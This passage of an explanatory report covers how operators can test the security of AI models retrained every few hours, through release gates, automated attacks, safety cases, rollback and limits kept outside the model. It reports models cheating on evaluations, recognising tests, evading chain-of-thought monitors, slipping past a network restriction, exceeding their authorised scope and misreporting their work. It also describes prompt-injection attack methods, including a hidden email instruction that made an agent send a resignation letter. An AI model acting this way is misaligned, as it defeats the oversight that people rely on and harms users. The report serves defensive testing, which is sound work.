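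Researchers simulated a diagnostic model and measured its sensitivity (the share of ill patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update could pass if it improved one measure and lost no more than five points on the other. In one simulation, each proposed model was 2.5 points worse than the current one on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, with the measure that got worse alternating each time. Each update could pass, but the model got worse on both measures over time. In another simulation, the proposed models improved at first, then alternately got worse and better.

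The table gives the sensitivity of the final model under four approval rules.

| Approval rule | Proposals kept getting worse | Proposals improved, then fell and rose |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

When the manufacturer's proposed updates kept getting worse, comparing each one only with the last approved version allowed a loss of about seven points in only about nine approved updates.

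Comparing each update with a fixed reference, such as the original version, limits the total loss to the agreed margin, apart from testing errors. In the five-hour example, a gate that allowed a one-point loss from the original would block further losses after ten updates, or about two days. The test would also be more practical, because telling a 10% success rate from 11% takes about 15,000 attempts instead of 1.4 million.

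A gate that compares every new version with a fixed reference does not protect later improvements. Suppose an operator reduces a model's attack success rate from 10% in January to 2% in March. If the gate still uses the January version as its reference, it could let the rate rise to 11%. The same problem explains the 74.9% in the table, because the original model was so weak that versions much worse than the current one could still pass.

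Comparing updates with every approved version worked well in both simulations. Feng and colleagues' rule limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of about 15 updates. For a medical device updated monthly, that window lasts more than a year. On a five-hour cycle, it lasts about three days, so the rule could still allow more than 20 bad approvals a year.

Stricter rules also delay good updates. In a simulation where a model improved as data accumulated, average specificity over the whole period was 85.8% under the strict rule and 92.8% when the manufacturer approved every update. Both approaches finished above 95%, so the main drawback of the strict rule was that patients spent longer with an older model.

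These results assume that the data stay much the same over time. When Feng and colleagues made the models' relative performance change over time, the strict rule finished with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) also notes that such protections hold only if the data distribution stays the same. Attackers who change their methods are likely to break this assumption.

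Feng and colleagues conclude that automatic rules can't control errors indefinitely without losing much of the benefit of updating. They suggest that experts review the system thoroughly every couple of years. A system updated every five hours would go through about 3,500 versions between reviews.

### How long outside testers get

AI companies release their most powerful models far less often than every five hours, but outside testers still have little time with them. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, collects the testing periods that companies and testers have disclosed. An AI model did the research and miclchen checked only some of it, so some details may be wrong. The last column shows how many times a model updated every five hours would change in the same period.

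| Model tested | Tester | Reported period | Five-hour updates in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days | 33 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks | 100 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks | 67 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | 8 days | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days | 38 |

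Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, at least 20 business days (four weeks) is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. All the periods in the table are shorter. A model updated every five hours would change 134 times in four weeks.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* says testing took six months for GPT-4 and sometimes less than a week for newer models. When the publication Obsolete asked about the report, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework. The periods in the table do not decline steadily after that, since METR had more time with GPT-5 than with GPT-4.5.

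These periods show how much time testers had, which may differ from how much they needed. Many of the tests also measured dangerous abilities instead of resistance to attack. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release but did not assess the model's risk of misuse.

Testers sometimes decide they need more time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received one version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. According to miclchen, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because the necessary experiments would have taken significant time to develop.

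Expert attack testing also requires many people. Microsoft's AI Red Team, a group that attacks models to find their weaknesses, used more than 70 experts over several weeks to test versions of GPT-5's reasoning model. Seventy people working full-time for three weeks would spend 1,050 working days on one model. Repeating this for 1,752 versions a year would take more than 8,000 full-time testers. A five-hour update would rarely need that much work, but an operator can't repeat a major expert assessment at every release.

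### Models that recognise tests

Even a test that finishes on time can mislead if the model recognises it and behaves differently. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer.

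METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded attempts that involved cheating, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. A comparison between two versions could therefore depend heavily on how often each one cheats and how testers score the cheating.

METR also saw the model reason about the evaluation environment. According to the news site Forkast, Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated in 16% of samples that it was being tested, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. As with Astra's lower misbehaviour count, part of the drop could be because the model's reasoning reveals less.

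METR warns that if future models show fewer signs of misbehaviour, they may have become better at avoiding detection. It says that tests before release can't show whether this has happened, because testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. Outside testers are unlikely to get that access and use it properly within a five-hour cycle.

Federico Cassano, the research lead for Cursor's own model, Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and then tries tricks to earn a higher reward. Jackson and colleagues note that simulating a computer is much easier than simulating the person using it. A security test in a simulated project may therefore miss what the same version does an hour later for a real customer.

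## How to assess security when releases are frequent

An operator who releases a version every five hours can't fully assess each one, but can test every version briefly, test some thoroughly, and limit the damage any version can do.

### Release gates

A gate on a five-hour cycle has to run without people, so engineers must decide in advance what counts as a failure. The gate loads the new version in an isolated environment, runs the tests and compares the scores with stored limits. It then sends the new version to the live servers or leaves the current one running.

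The gate should compare each new version with both the last version and a fixed reference. If the new version is much worse than the last one, the cause is probably the latest few hours of data or a recent change to the training code. Comparison with the fixed reference reveals small losses that add up over many releases. The operator can replace the reference whenever a later version passes a full assessment with a better score, so that the reference doesn't become too lenient as the model improves.

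A gate can also add up results over several versions, which makes small tests more useful. Factories do this with a cumulative sum chart. Suppose the gate makes 300 random attack attempts on each version, and about 1% normally succeed. After each version, the gate adds the number of successes to a running total and subtracts 4.33, which is between the three successes expected at 1% and the six expected at 2%. The gate resets the total to zero if it is negative and raises an alarm if it reaches 10.

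At a 1% success rate, the total stays near zero. If the rate doubles to 2%, the total grows by about 1.67 per version and reaches 10 after roughly six versions, or 30 hours. If one version's rate jumps to 10%, about 30 attacks succeed and the alarm goes off at once. When the success rate hasn't changed, the average gap between false alarms is at least 1,000 versions, or about seven months. Detecting the doubling to 2% in a single version would take about 2,300 attempts.

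The method gives attackers about a day to exploit a modest loss of security before it raises an alarm, and it would probably miss a modest weakness that lasted for only one version. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, so the gate needs to use many attack techniques.

The operator could set limits on how often two versions disagree on the same inputs, or on how much of the training data comes from new accounts, and run deeper tests when a release exceeds a limit. A change to the reward, the tools or the system prompt should trigger deeper tests even if the release is within those limits. NCSC lets operators decide how often people should test updates by hand, and accepts that this may be at every release.

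Deeper tests also need to run on fixed dates, because a patient attacker can keep every measurement below its limit, and attacks can improve while the model stays the same.

### Attacking every version automatically

Google DeepMind automated its attacks on Gemini because manual testing could not keep up with development. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of attacks that the company runs continuously against past, current and future versions of the model.

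In a typical test, a user asks Gemini to summarise an email or a calendar invitation in which an attacker has hidden an instruction. The earlier conversation contains the user's passport number. The attack succeeds only if Gemini calls a function that sends the number to the attacker. Real attackers can't see the conversation, so the researchers develop each instruction on one set of invented conversations and score it on another.

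The attacks search for effective instructions in three main ways. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) writes several candidates, keeps those that bring Gemini closest to the function call the attacker wants, and refines them. In the actor-critic method, one model writes an instruction and another suggests improvements based on how likely Gemini was to follow it. Beam search adds random tokens to a plain request and keeps those that make Gemini more likely to follow it.

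Google trained Gemini 2.5 to resist attacks like these. The table shows the success rate of each method's best instruction against the Flash models, without outside defences.

| Test and method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, actor-critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
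| Calendar, beam search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average success rate fell by 47 percentage points, but TAP still succeeded against Gemini 2.5 almost every time in the calendar test. Google had included the email function in the training but not the calendar one, which may partly explain TAP's success. It can't fully explain it, because the other two methods' success rates fell at least as much on the calendar as on email. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater general capability also helped the attacks written in ordinary language.

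The researchers also replayed 1,799 prompts containing instructions they had developed against Gemini 2.0. These attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 but only 18% on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues point out that without the new searches, they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness.

A gate therefore needs both kinds of test. Replaying old attacks is quick and shows whether an old weakness has returned, while a new search shows what an adaptive attacker might achieve. New searches can also be fairly fast. TAP needed 2,160 queries to find its best instruction in each test of Gemini 2.5. In batches of 25 to 50, as used on Gemini 2.0, that is about 43 to 86 rounds. If each round took 30 seconds, the search would finish within 45 minutes.

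Even a new search for attacks may underestimate the risk. Shi and colleagues compared new and reused attacks on Gemini 2.0 with eight defences in place. In 16 of 24 comparisons, attacks developed against the defended model did at least as well as those reused from the undefended one, but in the other eight the reused attacks did better. The researchers suspect that some defences disrupt the search without removing the weakness, so testers should try both kinds of attack and judge the defence by whichever does better.

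OpenAI has gone further by training a model to attack its browser agent, which reads web pages and clicks and types on a user's behalf. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains that the attacker learns from its successes and failures. Before settling on an attack, it can send a draft to a simulator, which returns the reasoning and actions that the draft would produce in the agent. The attacker can then revise the draft and try again. This gives it an advantage over outside attackers, who can't see the agent's reasoning.

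One of its attacks was an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the resignation letter instead. Other attacks led the agent through harmful tasks with tens or hundreds of steps.

When the attacker finds a new type of attack, OpenAI trains the agent to resist it and looks for ways to improve the surrounding safeguards. By December 2025, OpenAI had released an agent retrained this way to all users of the browser. The company published no success rates for the old and new agents, so outsiders can't tell how much security improved.

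Training the model against an automated attacker also makes that attacker a less reliable test, because the model may learn to resist that attacker's particular methods. The operator should reserve a different attacker for the test each version must pass before release, and never train on its attacks.

OpenAI tested its later releases with both old and new attacks. For GPT-6 Astra, it replayed jailbreaks from previous testing periods and then ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers. When it assessed GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, it found that resistance to jailbreaks had worsened. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying that it responded by adjusting both models' "refusal boundaries for high-risk requests". thezvi thinks this restored only part of the lost resistance.

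### Reusing earlier evidence

Operators can save time by repeating only the tests whose results an update could change. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) says GPT-5.2's safety measures are largely the same as those for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. OpenAI covered GPT-6.1 Terra in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), but the addendum has its own sections on jailbreaks and prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card for an October update, also has these sections.

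This division of the work is sensible because the description of a filter stays accurate until someone changes the filter, while an attack success rate applies only to the version tested. The reporting is still slow for a model that is updated every five hours. OpenAI published the October update, the Terra addendum and the GPT-6.2 card within 41 days, and such a model would go through about 197 versions in that time.

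For some small models, testers can reuse parts of an earlier mathematical proof, a technique called incremental verification. Cheng and Yan, and Ugare and colleagues, have developed methods for this. These methods usually aim to prove that no small change to an input can alter the model's answer. A program called a verifier calculates the range of values that each part of the network could take. If the ranges are too wide for a proof, it splits the problem into two cases, such as a neuron being on or off, and tries to prove each one.

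Suppose a proof has 200 cases. Each split turned one case into two, so the verifier made 199 splits, each after a failed attempt, and tried 399 proofs. After a small update, the verifier can start from the old 200 cases. If 180 still hold and the other 20 each need one more split, the new proof takes 240 attempts. Reaching the same 220 cases from the beginning would take 439, so reusing the old proof is about 1.8 times as fast.

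A verifier can save more work if an update changes only part of the network. Suppose the old proof shows that the outputs of layer 10 always stay within certain limits, and that the later layers give the right answer for any values within those limits. If the update changes only the first ten layers, the verifier only has to check that layer 10's outputs still stay within the limits.

Randomised smoothing provides a statistical guarantee that changes to an input below a certain size won't change the system's answer. The system makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, and gives the answer that the model chooses most often. The larger that answer's share, the larger the change it is guaranteed to withstand.

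Suppose the old version chose the winning answer for at least 80% of the noisy copies. The operator runs the new version on 1,000 of the same copies and gets the same answer every time. At 95% confidence, the versions disagree on less than 0.3% of copies, so the new version's share is at least 79.7%. Confidence in the 79.7% figure is slightly lower because the old measurement could also be wrong. Measuring the new version's share from scratch to within 0.3 percentage points would take about 48,000 copies. If the versions disagree often, the guarantee becomes much weaker, and the operator has to measure the share from scratch.

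None of this yet works at the scale of a large language model. Shi and colleagues note that formal worst-case guarantees are limited to small models in toy settings. A proof about small changes to an image would also provide little assurance against prompt injection, where the attacker can write anything.

### Safety cases that change with the system

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides the main claim into smaller ones and records the evidence for each. When part of the system changes, the operator can look up which claims depend on that part.

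The table gives part of a case for an assistant that reads and sends email. Its main claim is that outsiders can't use the assistant to obtain private data.

| Claim | Evidence | After retraining the model | After adding a tool that posts to websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model ignores at least 98% of hidden instructions | Attack tests | Test again | Test again with the tool |
| Separate software blocks email to addresses the user has not approved | Code review and tests | Still holds | Holds for email but does not cover the tool |
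| The servers run only approved model files | Attempts to load other files | Still holds | Still holds |
| Monitoring raises an alarm within 15 minutes | Regular drills | Repeat the drill if monitoring relies on the model's reasoning | Repeat the drill with the tool |

Retraining a model can invalidate claims about how well it can be monitored, even if the monitor hasn't changed. According to OpenAI's findings quoted by thezvi, in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its chain of thought.

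The operator also has to test the defences together. Shi and colleagues added a warning after the untrusted text, telling Gemini not to reveal private information. In the calendar test with TAP, attacks succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 with the warning, and 94.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5 without it. If the benefits of the warning and the training had been independent, the rate for Gemini 2.5 with the warning would have been about 10.2%. It was 6.2%, so the two defences worked better together than independence would predict, but defences can also interfere with each other. The warning also has a drawback, because users sometimes want an assistant to share their data with someone they trust.

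A safety case is most useful for frequent releases if its main claim depends mostly on parts that don't learn. If the claim depends entirely on the model's behaviour, every retraining calls it into question. A safety case can also leave out an important risk, just as OpenAI's release tests for the GPT-4o update left out flattery.

### Containing a bad version

In a staged release, the operator gives a new version to a small group first. Suppose a product has a million users and 5% of them try each version for an hour. If a fault affects one user in 10,000, about five people in the trial will encounter it, and the chance that at least one does is over 99%. If it affects one in a million, the chance is only 5%. A staged release is much better at catching accidents than attacks, because an attacker who has planted a backdoor can wait until everyone has the new version before using it.

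An operator can instead release a model first to users it trusts. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra went first to a limited set of organisations in an access programme, with paying customers to follow within days. OpenAI kept the model's most powerful hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers. Restricting access limits who can misuse the model, but trusted testers may not use it as ordinary customers would.

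Monitoring helps only if a person or an automated system can respond to an alarm quickly. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be offline during training got round a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the training run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. If a new version is released every five hours, that delay is half the time each version is in use, so the live system needs to be able to shut off a tool or restore an earlier version without waiting for a person.

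Query limits can slow an attacker's search. If each account is limited to 100 queries a day, TAP's 2,160 queries would take one account 22 days. An attacker with 22 accounts could still finish in a day, so the operator also needs to look for accounts that behave alike.

#### Data lineage and signed files

Data lineage is a record of where data came from and which model versions used it. For each version, the operator should record the training data, the code, the settings and the version it started from. If someone finds a poisoned record, the operator can then identify every version it may have influenced. If the model is fine-tuned every five hours, a record that entered the training data three days ago may have influenced about 14 versions. NCSC recommends being able to trace an error or attack to its source throughout the learning process.

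Signatures stop anyone from swapping the approved model for another. When a version passes the gate, the software calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and signs it with a secret key. The live servers load only files with a valid signature. The training job must not have access to the key, or an attacker who takes over the job could approve their own model. The signature should also cover the system prompt, filters and thresholds.

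A valid signature shows only that the file is the one that passed the gate. If an attacker poisoned the training data and the tests did not detect it, the poisoned model will also have a valid signature.

#### Why rollback can fail

Rollback removes a faulty version from service but does not change the training data. Suppose poisoned data enter the data store before the operator trains version 100, and the operator discovers them while version 114 is live. The operator restores version 99, and the attack stops working. Five hours later, the training job reads the same store and may produce another poisoned model. If the job uses the last 30 days of data, this can happen at every update until the poisoned records are 30 days old.

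A proper recovery takes several steps:

1. Stop training and prevent new versions from going live.
2. Use the lineage records to find the earliest version that could contain the poison.
3. Restore the version before it and replay recent attacks on it, since it lacks any fixes made afterwards.
4. Remove the attacker's data from the training store, from any stored examples for replay, and from saved memories.
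5. Check data that users produced with the poisoned versions, because their behaviour may reflect the attack.
6. Retrain on what remains and send the result through the gate.

The operator must also have kept a clean version. Keeping every version for 30 days means storing 144 files, which come to 14.4 terabytes if each is 100 gigabytes. A slow poisoning attack may go unnoticed for more than 30 days, so it makes sense to keep some older versions too.

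### Keeping limits outside the model

The strongest protection against a bad update is to put important limits in software that the update can't change. NCSC suggests using ordinary components, such as fixed if-then rules, to restrict a model's effect on the rest of the system. For example, a payment assistant might need separate approval for any transfer above £100. An attacker who takes complete control of the model still couldn't make a £5,000 transfer without that approval. The attacker could try fifty transfers of £100 instead, so the software also needs a daily limit.

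Instructions to the model are much weaker than limits like these. In AISI's supply chain tests, Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope but took it anyway, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Its reasons included that the action was harmless and that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training for its most capable systems after its own incidents and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. However, the agent that reached a chatbot on 20 September was already supposed to be offline. Outside limits like this can also have faults, so operators need to test them when the network or the tools change.

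These limits can't prevent harm that falls within the model's permissions, such as a misleading summary of an email. NCSC also warns that restricting a model can make it less useful, so the operator has to decide which actions are worth the risk.

#### Slowing the updates

An operator can also make more time for testing by releasing less often. With one release a day instead of one every five hours, the operator can test each version for several hours. Releasing less often does more harm when the model goes out of date quickly. In tests, ByteDance found little benefit from updating every 30 minutes instead of every hour. Cursor has a stronger reason for short cycles because its training works best on data from the current version.

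A system can also update different parts at different speeds. A spam filter, for example, could add dangerous addresses to a blocklist within minutes and retrain its model only once a week.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September it announced that it had shelved the model after internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). The model sometimes went beyond its authorised task without checking with the user, and did not always report its actions accurately.

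Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, says GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the report did not identify. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and describing its work to users.

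Mint reports that the model did improve on "model laziness", the tendency to slack off when a task becomes difficult. OpenAI had to balance this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. A gate that averaged all the scores might have approved the model because gains on some measures could have offset losses on others. Setting a minimum for each important measure avoids this problem.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, 50 days after announcing that it had shelved GPT-6.1. In the passages thezvi quotes, OpenAI says that the new models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work.

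This resembles one of the faults that kept GPT-6.1 from release. The fault may have been less serious in GPT-6.2, or OpenAI may have judged that other improvements and safeguards made up for it. Comparing all three models' scores on the same tests, along with the minimum OpenAI required, would help settle the question.

An operator that shelves a major model may wait months for the next one. On a five-hour release cycle, rejecting a version usually means losing only a few hours of learning. Operators who release often can therefore apply stricter release criteria, even though they have less time to test each version.

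### An example schedule

The following example schedule is for a programming model that an operator retrains every five hours. A real operator would set the limits according to the model's past results and the harm a failure could cause.

| When | What runs | What stops a release |
|---|---|---|
| Every cycle, before training | Checks on the source, amount and labels of new data | One source supplies more than 1% of the data, and the operator can't remove the excess |
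| Every cycle, after training | Accuracy tests, 500 old attacks and 300 fresh attack attempts | A score falls below its minimum or too far below the last or reference version, or the running total of successful fresh attacks reaches 10 |
| Every cycle, at release | Signature check, then a one-hour trial with 5% of users | The signature is invalid, or complaints or blocked actions rise above a set level |
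| Every day | Two adaptive attack searches on the live version, and a test for leaked training data | A search beats the live version much more often than the reference version, or the model reveals private data |
| Every month | Two weeks of expert attacks on a frozen copy, new test cases, a rollback drill and a review of the safety case | Experts find a serious weakness that also works on the live version, or the drill fails |
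| Before any unusual change | The daily tests, plus expert tests of whatever the change could affect | Any failure above, or a claim in the safety case that no longer has evidence |

Unusual changes include a new reward, tool, data source or system prompt. The data checks come before training because removing suspicious data is much easier than removing its influence from a trained model. The operator can collect data for the next cycle during the live trial.

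At about 15 cents a query, the average for SecPO's hardened model, the 800 attacks on each version would cost $120, or about $210,000 a year for all versions. Two daily searches of 2,000 queries each would add about $220,000 a year. Costs would be much higher if each attack had to run through a long programming task, but the operator could then attack every version with short tasks and save the long ones for the daily tests.

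By the time the experts finished a monthly assessment, the copy they tested would be about 67 versions old. The operator should immediately try the experts' successful attacks on the live version and add them to the set that the gate replays. The best version to pass a full monthly assessment becomes the new reference.

A backdoor with a rare trigger would probably pass all these attack tests, so the main defenses against it in this schedule are the data checks and permissions outside the model. For example, the operator might let the model edit files in the user's project but require a person to approve any change to passwords or to the software that releases the finished product.

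If a new version fails a test, the current one stays in service and the operator tries again in the next cycle. After three failures in a row, training should stop until someone has examined the data and the training code, because another run would probably fail for the same reason. If the live version causes a serious alarm, the system should immediately switch off the affected tools and restore the newest version that passed the daily tests and does not have the same weakness. Training should restart only after someone has found the cause and removed any bad data from the store.
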